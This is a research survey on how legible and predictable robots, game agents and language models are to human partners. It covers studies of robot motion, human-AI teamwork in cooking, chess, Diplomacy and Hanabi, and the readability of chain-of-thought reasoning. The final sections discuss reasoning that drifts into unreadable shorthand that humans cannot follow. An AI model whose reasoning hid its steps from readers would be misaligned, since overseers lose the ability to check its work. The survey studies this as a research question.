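Here P(G) is the probability the observer gave G beforehand, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. The cost of the movement so far drops out because it is the same whichever cup the robot is reaching for. The observer therefore favours the cup towards which the hand has made the most progress.

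For simplicity, assume that the cost of a path is its length, at one unit per 5 centimetres, and that both cups seem equally likely at first. The table compares the straight path with two that bend to the right before turning back to the cup.

| Path | Total length | Probability of the right-hand cup when the hand is halfway forward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 cm | 71% |
| Bends 10 cm to the right | 45.6 cm | 91% |
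| Bends 25 cm to the right | 64.3 cm | 96% |

Bending the path by 10 centimetres makes it 11% longer and the target much clearer. But an observer who already knew the target would see the bend as a pointless detour.

In the model, an even larger bend makes the target clearer still, because the two cups are the only possible targets. A real observer might wonder whether the robot is reaching for either cup. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the path could depart from what people expect. Exaggeration within this limit made the robot's intention easier to recognise, but people found larger departures confusing and became less sure of the target.

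Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested the idea in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* with 18 people who prepared tea orders alongside a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the target 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. They finished the order only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been due to chance. Some people spent the time they saved looking back to check that they were right. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage because the direct path already made the target clear.

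The robot also followed paths from a planner that only avoided collisions. These slowed people down considerably, but the comparison exaggerates the problem because Dragan and colleagues deliberately picked the least legible of several such paths.

Afterwards, people tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable one, and some called the direct path inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were reinterpreting the motion that had been easy to work with as the one they had expected. They asked 16 other people, who had no tea to prepare, to imagine the robot's movement and then watch videos of both versions. About 70% chose the direct path as the one they had expected. Asking people after a task whether a robot was predictable may therefore measure how helpful it was rather than whether they could have foreseen its movements.

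### Getting used to a robot

If strange behaviour is consistent, people might learn to predict it. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 people to imagine how a robot would reach for a bottle and then pick the motion they expected from three videos. They picked the robot's actual motion 62% of the time before, and 77% of the time after, watching 13 examples of the robot reaching for bottles in different places.

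Another group watched a less natural version, in which the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than people do when they reach. This group picked the actual motion 34% of the time before seeing the examples, about the rate for random guessing, and 48% of the time afterwards. Even after the examples, they predicted less accurately than the first group had before any practice.

Other groups watched 21 or 29 examples of the unnatural motion, but they did no better than those who watched 13. When the options included a more natural motion, people who had just studied the unnatural one still chose the more natural motion 48% of the time and the robot's actual motion 43% of the time.

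This is fairly direct evidence that people find a robot easier to predict when it moves more as they do. But a planner produced the more natural motion without using human recordings. It searched for short paths that kept clear of obstacles, with equal weight on every joint. For a simple reach, this ordinary efficiency objective was enough to produce motion that people found fairly predictable, although a different choice of weights made the motion strange.

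### Where language models fail

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can expect language models to be right on easy questions. Across several families of models, the models did better on questions that people found easier. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions didn't create a range of easy questions on which people could rely on them.

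Models can share people's weaknesses without making exactly the same errors. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models, like people, reason less well when a problem is abstract or conflicts with what they expect to be true. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. The errors of models and people differed more on the Wason task, a harder puzzle about choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Knowing roughly what people find difficult may therefore help a user predict a model's average performance, but not its answer to a particular question.

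Newer models have stopped making some of these errors. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026), OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly on a reading-comprehension test. People did worse than a range of models when the test made it hard for them to reread the text. Anyone who expected o1-mini and GPT-5 to succeed on this test would have predicted their results correctly. But the study didn't collect predictions, so it doesn't show whether people can predict how newer models behave on tasks where they still fail.

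A higher success rate can also make people's forecasts more accurate without improving their understanding of the model. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who always expects it to succeed will forecast correctly 95% of the time but miss every failure. For someone who has to step in when the model fails, the share of failures they foresee matters more than overall accuracy. In the moon-landing experiment, students foresaw 54–58% of the AI's failures and about 66% of the human operator's. Those failures were common and the students received no feedback, so the figures may not apply to systems that rarely fail.

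### Whether looking human helps with prediction or trust

Participants in the navigation and Mario studies judged how human-like the agents were but did not predict their behaviour, while Kandul and colleagues asked for predictions without asking about human-likeness. A direct test would collect both for the same agents and check whether those judged more human-like were easier to predict.

Whether a human-like agent is easier to predict probably depends on which human traits it has. Moving smoothly towards an obvious goal should make an agent more human-like and easier to anticipate. But people judging Mario play also took mistakes as a sign of a human player, and an agent that makes mistakes at odd moments is harder to predict than one that never makes them.

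Unpredictable motion can make a machine seem more like it has a mind. The tea-making robot's collision-avoiding paths came from a planner that searched at random, yet some people thought the robot was tricking them or had its own agenda. A couple of them rated this version as the most intelligent. On average, people trusted it less than the predictable and legible versions, but they didn't trust the legible version significantly more than the predictable one.

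These ratings measure how much people trusted a robot, not whether that trust was justified. In their work on familiarisation, Dragan and Srinivasa tested this more objectively by asking 16 people to stand as close to the robot as they could without being hit when it reached for an object. After watching examples of its motion, people stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and half of them were now too close.

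Five of the eight people who had watched the more natural motion stood too close, compared with three of the eight who had watched the less natural one. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Across both groups, the evidence that watching the examples made people trust the robot too much was only marginally significant. Because of this overall effect, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, since it might keep people from trusting a robot too much.

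## Experiments with human and weaker partners

When an agent shares a task with a partner, the result depends on what the partner does. A partner who can't tell what the agent is doing is more likely to get in its way or undo its work, so an agent performs better if it is easy to understand. Experiments can measure an agent's solo score (earned alone or with copies of itself), the score of a team it joins, and whether people want it as a partner. The agent that ranks first on one of these measures often doesn't rank first on another.

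*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why self-play prepares agents for opponents better than for partners. In both, the agent assumes that the other player will choose the best move. When the players are opponents, the agent picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. When the players share a score, the agent aims for 8 points, which also requires the right move from its partner. The partner chooses a different move, and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

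### Chess with a partner who may have to take over

A chess engine normally plays all of its side's moves, so it can enter a position that only an engine could handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, removed that advantage with a tag-team game. Each side has a strong engine and a weak one that can't consult each other, and a coin flip before every move decides which of the two plays it. Both teams used the same weak engine, the Maia network that imitates players rated 1100. The opposing team's strong engine was a superhuman version of Leela.

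The coin toss changes which moves are good. Suppose a sacrifice gives a 90% chance of winning if the strong engine plays the team's next move, but only 40% if the weak one does. A quieter move gives 75% and 65%. The strong engine playing alone should choose the sacrifice, but in the tag-team game the quieter move is better, because it wins 70% of the time on average and the sacrifice wins 65%.

Hamade and colleagues built three strong engines for this game. The expector looks two moves ahead, one by each side. It considers all four outcomes of the next two coin flips, uses models of the other players to predict their moves, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. The tree agent adds a search to Maia, so it explores the continuations that a weak player would probably choose and never consults a strong engine. The attuned agent is a copy of Leela trained further on tag-team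 games between teams that each pair Leela with Maia.

They also tested versions of these agents in "hand and brain", a chess variant people also play. The stronger partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weaker partner decides which one to move and where. The table shows the share of points each engine took against Leela, counting a draw as half a win. In the team games, both sides had the same weak partner, so an engine as good as Leela in that role would take 50%.

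| Strong engine | Solo: ordinary chess | Team: tag-team | Team: hand and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% | about 56% |
| Tree agent | 0.5% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Attuned agent | 12.5% | 55.0% | about 56% |
| Maia | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

All three agents lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess, but their teams beat Leela's team in both variants. The tree agent led the best hand-and-brain team, even though it won almost no games by itself.

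When Hamade and colleagues gave the strong engine's role to a second copy of Maia, the most similar partner possible, the team lost badly (last row). This result counts against the simpler explanation that Leela is a poor partner just because it is so much stronger than Maia, since any weaker engine would then suit Maia better.

The expector's moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but its weak partner's moves were better than those of the identical engine on Leela's team, and this second difference was four times as large. The expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner's moves reduced it by 3.37 points on average, compared with 4.21 for the weak engine on Leela's team.

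Some of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing weak engine. Hamade and colleagues tested one version of the expector that only tried to exploit that engine and another that only tried to help its own partner. The first took 62.5% of the points and the second took 57.0%. The 57.0% figure is probably the better guide to what an agent gains by being a good partner, since most shared tasks have no weak opponent to exploit.

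The agents' results also depended on how well their model of the partner matched the actual partner. The expector designed for the 1100-rated Maia scored 53.0% when its weak partner was the Maia for 1900-rated players, while the tree agent scored only 41.5%. Hamade and colleagues then used models of 23 individual players as weak partners, while the expector relied on the generic Maia with the nearest rating. It scored a median of 53.3% and did reliably better than Leela with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a version of Stockfish weakened to the same strength as the 1100-rated Maia, the expector's score fell to 44.0%. Weakened engines make different mistakes from people, so an agent designed for one kind of weak player can be a bad partner for another of equal strength.

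No people took part in these games. Maia fails to predict about half of the moves people play, and unlike a person, it can't adapt to a partner's habits over several games.

### Sharing a kitchen with people

Carroll and colleagues tested AI agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points, which go to the team. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks easily block each other, and in one kitchen neither cook can make soup without the other.

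They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two clones on separate halves of the recordings. One clone served as a practice partner for an agent, and the other stood in for a new human partner in tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but struggled with the stand-in, often doing no better than a clone did in their place. The agent that had practised with a clone usually did better than both the self-play agents and the clone. The clone was therefore more useful as a training partner than as the agent itself because, as in the corridor example, acting exactly as people do isn't always the best way to work with them.

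Relying too closely on the clone also caused problems. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that worked out the best response to the first clone's exact behaviour. The planner got stuck in loops when paired with the second clone, although both clones had learned from the same group of players.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone earned reliably higher team scores than the agents trained without human data. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best of the others in the remaining two. In some kitchens, teams of a person and this agent also outscored pairs of people.

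Carroll and colleagues describe how the self-play agents seemed to go wrong. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into anyone who didn't until that person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited for their partner to serve the soup from it while the partner was filling the other.

The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people adapted. For example, some learned which route a self-play agent always took to the serving counter and kept out of its way. The team's score then recovered, but only because the person had learned the agent's odd habits, and the score doesn't measure the effort that took.

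### Practising with varied partners instead of human data

Clones behave more erratically than self-play agents, so Carroll and colleagues also considered whether practising with one helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that sufficiently varied training without human data might recover most of the lost performance.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested an approach of this kind in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could develop its own habits, and saved three versions of each: one untrained, one halfway to its final score and one fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 versions. These partners never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

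Training with unskilled partners greatly improved the new agent's results. When it played with a clone of human players, the team served an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had practised just with fully trained partners. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0, so an agent that has practised only with experts apparently can't help a beginner. More training partners also helped, up to a point. The team with the clone served 8.4 soups when the training partners came from four self-play agents and 10.8 when they came from 128, hardly more than with 32.

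In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents, the agent trained with varied partners earned the highest team scores, ahead of self-play agents and an agent that had practised with a clone, as in the earlier experiment. This shows that people can work well with an agent that has never seen human play. It is weaker evidence that human data adds nothing, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, less than a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and a better clone might have trained a better agent.

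The new agent also behaved like people in at least one other way. In kitchens with two pots, people and the new agent used both pots about equally, while all the other agents strongly favoured one. On a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used), people scored 0.14 and the new agent 0.11. The agent had no human pattern to copy, but an agent that must work with many different partners has good reason to be flexible about which pot it uses.

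People also said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured the new agent over every other agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with a clone (p = 0.047). They clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to one from a group of 32 agents trained together (p = 0.003), although the two earned about the same team score. Participants' comments suggest some differences that the scores didn't measure. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck until the participant moved.

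Practice partners can vary and still all have the same goal. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if people have aims that the reward doesn't capture. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example set in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, but an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method still adds onions to the pot. The mixture matches no order and earns nothing.

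Later methods search more deliberately for different ways of cooperating. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Teams with the best agent scored higher than the 3.25 people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The researchers attribute this to the agent knowing several human-like conventions and coping when people departed from them. The result comes from one small kitchen, however, and was only just statistically significant.

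### Diplomacy with anonymous players

Human data may matter more in games that allow too many conventions for a pool of practice partners to cover. Diplomacy may be such a game, even when players cannot talk to each other. DORA, an earlier self-play agent, reached superhuman level in a two-player version without human data, but in the full seven-player game it did well only with copies of itself.

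*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the KL-penalised search described earlier to all of self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, uses a range of values for the penalty strength λ instead of a single one, because some people play by habit and others calculate more.

When Diplodocus plans its orders, it assumes that all players, itself included, have λ values from this range. It then chooses its own orders with a low λ. It therefore uses human data to predict how the other players will act and how they will expect it to act, but it can depart further from human habits when that improves its results.

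Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew who was who. Two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third in a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

Diplodocus outscored nearly everyone in Diplomacy, a game where success depends on what people expect. The game has only one winner, so these are individual scores, although they depended on cooperation. They don't measure how well anyone else did, and Bakhtin and colleagues' results don't show whether people would have chosen Diplodocus as an ally.

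### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

People who use an AI system for advice learn when to rely on it. They may accept its answers on routine cases and check the unusual ones themselves. Even an update that makes the system more accurate can disrupt this arrangement, because the new version may fail on cases that users have stopped checking. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.

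Suppose a clinic's model reads 100 scans, 80 routine and 20 unusual. It gets every routine scan right but only five of the unusual ones. The doctor has learned this, so she accepts its answers on the routine scans and reads the unusual ones herself, getting 18 right. A new model gets all 20 unusual scans right but makes eight mistakes on the routine ones.

| | Old model | New model, doctor's habits unchanged |
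|---|---|---|
| Model's routine scans correct | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Model's unusual scans correct | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Solo score | 85% | 92% |
| Team score | 80 + 18 = 98% | 72 + 18 = 90% |

The model's accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but the team's falls by eight. If the doctor notices the change and accepts every answer from the new model, the team reaches 92%, still worse than before. The doctor could easily avoid the old model's mistakes because they were all in one place. The new model makes fewer mistakes, but the doctor can't tell which routine scans to check.

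Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. The old model got 85 scans right. Of these, the new one gets 72 of the 80 routine scans and all five of the unusual ones right, so its compatibility is 77/85, or about 91%. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three datasets, and proposed an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model handled correctly. This resembles a penalty for departing from human behaviour, but it compares the new model with the old one instead of with people. A heavier penalty protects what users have learned, but it can limit how much the model improves.

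In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues argue that designers should train the model for the team's result. If a user is going to handle a case alone, better advice on it doesn't help, so it may be worth giving up some accuracy there to make the model more dependable on cases where the user will accept its advice. They calculated the team results rather than observing them, and the calculation assumes that users know when to accept advice. Real users may take a while to learn that.

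### Which Hanabi partners people prefer

Hanabi is a hard test of partners because players have to interpret each other's hints. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Agents trained separately also have trouble playing together. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from different training runs scored barely above zero out of 25 when paired, although such agents could do well with partners from their own run.

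Rule-based agents avoid this problem by following conventions that programmers took from human play. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), the best of them had averaged 15 points with people, compared with 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. The paper also reports that people regarded rule-based agents as better teammates, even though learning agents had slightly overtaken them in performance.

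In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) found that people earned similar team scores with learned and rule-based agents but strongly preferred the rule-based agent.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested more agents with 241 people. The researchers first had AI agents play each other and measured properties such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it cooperated with other agents. Some of these measures predicted people's preferences better than the score the person and the agent achieved together. So developers might be able to screen out unpopular partners before testing them with people, though a correlation across a handful of Hanabi agents may not hold in other tasks.

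### Letting people contribute

Hanabi agents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which trait people like. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, instead started with one agent and changed a single rule at a time. Their 287 participants each played a game with an agent. Both players steer markers around a circular arena to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points, aiming for the highest combined score. One round had at most five targets available at once, and another had at most 15.

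Each person played with two of the five agents and then chose between them. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the other one they played with.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans for its own points and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
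| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the other half of the arena | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses about as long as the person does between targets | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent collected the most points for itself, and its human partners collected the fewest. With few targets, its team had the highest combined score, narrowly ahead of the Omit agent's. With many targets, the Omit agent's team was slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The Omit agent scored less because it held back, but its partners largely made up the difference. It was therefore about as good for the team as the Ignorant agent, and people chose it roughly three times as often.

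The Delay agent is the most direct test of human-likeness, since it copies the person's pace. But among people who had tried both the Omit and Delay agents, 77% chose Omit when there were few targets and 65% when there were many. They evidently cared more about having a partner that kept out of their way than one that worked as slowly as they did.

Mayer and colleagues then looked for measures that predicted each person's choice. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that "stole" targets they were already chasing. Together, these objective measures predicted 62% of choices.

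People's ratings of the agents predicted 84% of choices with few targets and 81% with many. In both conditions, people were more likely to choose an agent they rated as having a similar playing style. With few targets, they also tended to choose the agent that felt more like a teammate, and with many, the one that was more fun and easier to play with. Understanding the agent's intentions had only a modest effect, and only with many targets. But people gave these ratings just before they chose, so someone who already preferred an agent may have rated it higher on everything.

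Understanding may also have had a small effect because the agents were about equally easy to understand. All five switched plans only if the new one promised at least 20% more points. In pilot tests, people found agents with a lower threshold erratic and those with a higher one rigid. Mayer and colleagues had therefore made every agent somewhat predictable, including the unpopular one, and people's ratings of how well they understood the agents hardly differed.

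### Warmth, competence and the choice to play alone

In the kitchen and arena experiments, both partners want the same result. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested what people prefer when their interests partly conflict with their partner's. In the game they used, Coins, two players collect coins of two colours, one assigned to each player. Any coin earns the player who takes it 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also deducts 2 points from that player. Both do best if each collects only their own colour, but either can gain by taking every coin.

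The experiment used two trained agents, a selfish one that took any coin and a considerate one that learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Each also had a "trembling" version that replaced half of its actions with random ones. After each game, people rated how warm and well-intentioned the agent was, and how competent and intelligent. As expected, they rated the considerate agents as warmer and the versions without the random actions as more competent.

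Three studies involved a total of 501 people. In the first two, people said which of two agents they preferred. In the third, each person played with one agent and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. This choice affected their earnings, so it is better evidence than a stated preference. The second and third studies added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points.

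The table compares how well people's scores and their impressions accounted for their preferences. A value of 0 means a fit no better than guessing the overall average every time, and 1 means a perfect fit.

| Study | People | Fit using the person's score | Fit using warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stated preference | 101 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2: stated preference, no losses | 99 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
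| 3: choice to play together or alone | 301 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

In all three studies, people strongly favoured the agents they saw as warmer. In the first two, after accounting for warmth, they tended to favour the agent they saw as less competent. Competence made no clear difference in the third.

McKee and colleagues had not expected this and leave the reason open. People may dislike competence in a partner with bad intentions. They preferred the selfish agent that acted at random half the time to the steady selfish one, which was better at taking their coins. If so, being predictable is not always enough to make an agent the preferred partner. A player can easily foresee that the steady selfish agent will take the nearest coin, but would still rather play with the more random one. The same preference may not hold in a purely cooperative game, where a clumsy partner's mistakes would lose people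 points.

One participant felt bad that a considerate agent was "too nice", and tried not to take many points from it. Another was so angry with a selfish agent that they wanted to download the program and erase the character from the game.

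## Language models: readable reasoning, warmth and accuracy

A partner in a kitchen or a card game has to work out an agent's plans from its actions. Language models ought to be easier to follow, because many write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. They first learn to write from human text, so this reasoning starts out in fairly ordinary language. Later training may change this, depending on what it rewards.

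### What outcome-only training leaves free

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding tasks. Suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If y is the right answer to question x, the expected reward is the probability of giving it:

π(y|x) = Σ π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

The sum runs over every piece of reasoning z that the model might write. Reasoning affects the reward only through the answers it leads to. Two models that are right 80% of the time both get a reward of 0.8, even if one writes clear English and the other a private shorthand.

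Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that training with verifiable rewards sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language. Training a model to copy worked solutions does set a limit, because a model can't move arbitrarily far from a fixed body of text while copying it well. But the lack of a limit doesn't itself cause drift, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller therefore expected drift mainly on tasks that require something the model can't already do.

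They tested this with three small models and grade-school maths problems. They trained each model in two ways, by rewarding right answers and by having it copy worked solutions, with five runs of each. Other small models then read the first part of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and predicted the answer it would reach. The reasoning counted as more legible the more often these predictions were correct.

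For the Llama and Gemma models, reward training produced less legible reasoning than copying did, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. One Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. For the Qwen model, the choice of method made almost no difference. Before any training, Qwen already produced the right answer about 61% of the time, though it often went on to write further questions of its own. Llama did so about 8% of the time and Gemma 3%, so they had much more to discover. These results fit the prediction, but they come from three models and one set of problems, and the models differ in other ways too.

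Llama and Gemma models from separate reward-training runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models that had learned by copying. The runs seem to have diverged, much as separately trained Hanabi agents develop conventions that other agents don't share.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce performance. The measure is the KL divergence of the model from people, which grows when the model rarely writes something that people sometimes write, including wrong answers. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model's reasoning is indistinguishable from theirs. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.37 nats. At 99.9999% it is 1.06 nats, and it keeps growing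 as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that always wrote the same clear English proof would also have a large drift, even though its reasoning is readable.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem most people get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then gave the right answer would have changed what the reasoning means. That is a fair point about very hard problems, but the model's reasoning could still be readable, since an argument can be clear even if nobody has thought of it before. The proof also doesn't show how much a given limit would reduce reward, and they haven't yet tested it by experiment.

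### Rewards for keeping to one language

In the best-known case of drift, the developers measured how much performance they lost by correcting it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding right answers and a fixed layout. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of having the model copy worked examples, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

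For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reward for right answers:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, a correct solution scores 1.5 when half of it is in the right language and 2 when all of it is. A wrong answer written entirely in the right language scores 1.

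To test how this reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed under control, maths performance was comparable and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable output.

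The full R1 model scored 79.8% on the same mathematics competition, slightly above R1-Zero. This shows that a model can start from human-style reasoning, be rewarded for consistent language and still match a model that had neither. It doesn't isolate the effect of the language reward, because R1 also went through several further stages of training.

The reward is a narrow test of readability, since nonsense in English gets the maximum score. Mixing languages can also be human-like, and Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people do it often. But a reader who knows only one of the languages won't be able to follow the text, so the more legible model here isn't clearly the more human-like one.

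Others have also found only a small loss of performance when the reward is part of training. According to *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), the developers of another reasoning model, Magistral, made its language much more consistent with minimal loss of performance. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that, across nine models and 11 training languages, rewarding reasoning in a language other than English left only a small gap in performance. However, some combinations of model and language led to large losses on other languages or tasks.

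*GRPO Beyond English* also cites earlier findings that forcing an already trained model to reason in a chosen language often severely reduces its accuracy. A model trained with this requirement has a chance to learn to reason well under it, which may explain the difference. A drop in accuracy when the requirement is added after training is therefore a poor guide to how much readable reasoning must reduce accuracy.

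### The dispute over illegible reasoning

Some reports describe reasoning much stranger than a mixture of two languages. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models, using another language model to grade how hard their reasoning was to read. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then gave the final answer in coherent prose. The Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Larger models tended to reason less legibly than smaller ones trained in the same way, and legibility got worse as questions got harder.

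Jose also tested whether the strange passages were useful. When the model had to answer using only the reasoning it had written before legibility fell below a set threshold, accuracy dropped by 53%. This suggests that the later text helped. But cutting the reasoning short also leaves the model less room to work and removes any clear steps after the cut. A designer would want to know how illegible reasoning compares with readable reasoning of the same length, which this test did not measure.

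The R1 results turned out to depend on which company ran the model. Anyone can download R1, so many companies offer access to copies of it, and a badly configured copy can behave differently from the original. A 2026 re-run used Jose's code and the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, but accessed R1 through a different company. Higher illegibility scores mean the reasoning was harder to read.

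| R1 on the same questions | Original run | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 29.4% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No response in the re-run scored above 5. The published figure is 29.4%, while a recount of the original data gives 20.3%. Both are far above zero.

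The second copy was easier to read and better at the task. On the questions where the first copy's reasoning was least legible, the first copy was wrong 78% of the time and the second 48%. The simplest explanation is that the first copy was damaged, which made its reasoning both worse and harder to read. The paper's author has since accepted that the re-run undercuts some of the paper's conclusions, and that the grader marked some reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow.

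The finding that R1 often writes gibberish therefore doesn't hold up. The author thinks the QwQ results depend less on which company runs the model, but isn't confident of this. The author also compared 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall link between legibility and accuracy, although legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. If that holds for properly configured models, developers could favour readable reasoning without losing much accuracy.

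Illegible reasoning does still occur. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was poorly readable. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's findings without mentioning the re-run, but they also reproduce some of GPT-5's internal reasoning, revealed when the evaluation organisation METR tested the model. That reasoning includes the unexplained phrase "Ear illusions." One example can't show how often this happens, and outsiders can't easily find out because most companies now publish only summaries of their models' reasoning.

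### Reasoning that weaker models can use

Reasoning can also be hard to follow without containing gibberish, because a strong model may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on maths, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models anywhere from the first 2% of each piece to all of it, and had them finish the problem. A reasoning model scored well if its partial reasoning often led the weaker models to the right answer.

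Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest on this measure. Their ranking is more mixed than that.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

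Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness to weaker models. The overall ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The most accurate model ranked second to last, but the third most accurate ranked first, and the model in last place had only middling accuracy. These results provide little evidence that a more capable model has to be harder to learn from.

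Length was more strongly related to the score. Models that wrote more tended to help weaker models more, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-12B averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while OpenReasoning averaged 5,716. Long reasoning is slower, more expensive and can be tedious to read, so the trade-off may be more between thoroughness and brevity than between thoroughness and accuracy.

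R1 and QwQ, two of the models Jose found hard to read, came third and fourth. Aside from any faulty copies, the two studies also differed in what they measured. Jose's grader checked for nonsensical text, whereas a weaker model can pick out the useful steps and ignore the rest. Roytburg and colleagues also used only problems that all the reasoning models had solved, and Jose found legibility was worst on hard questions.

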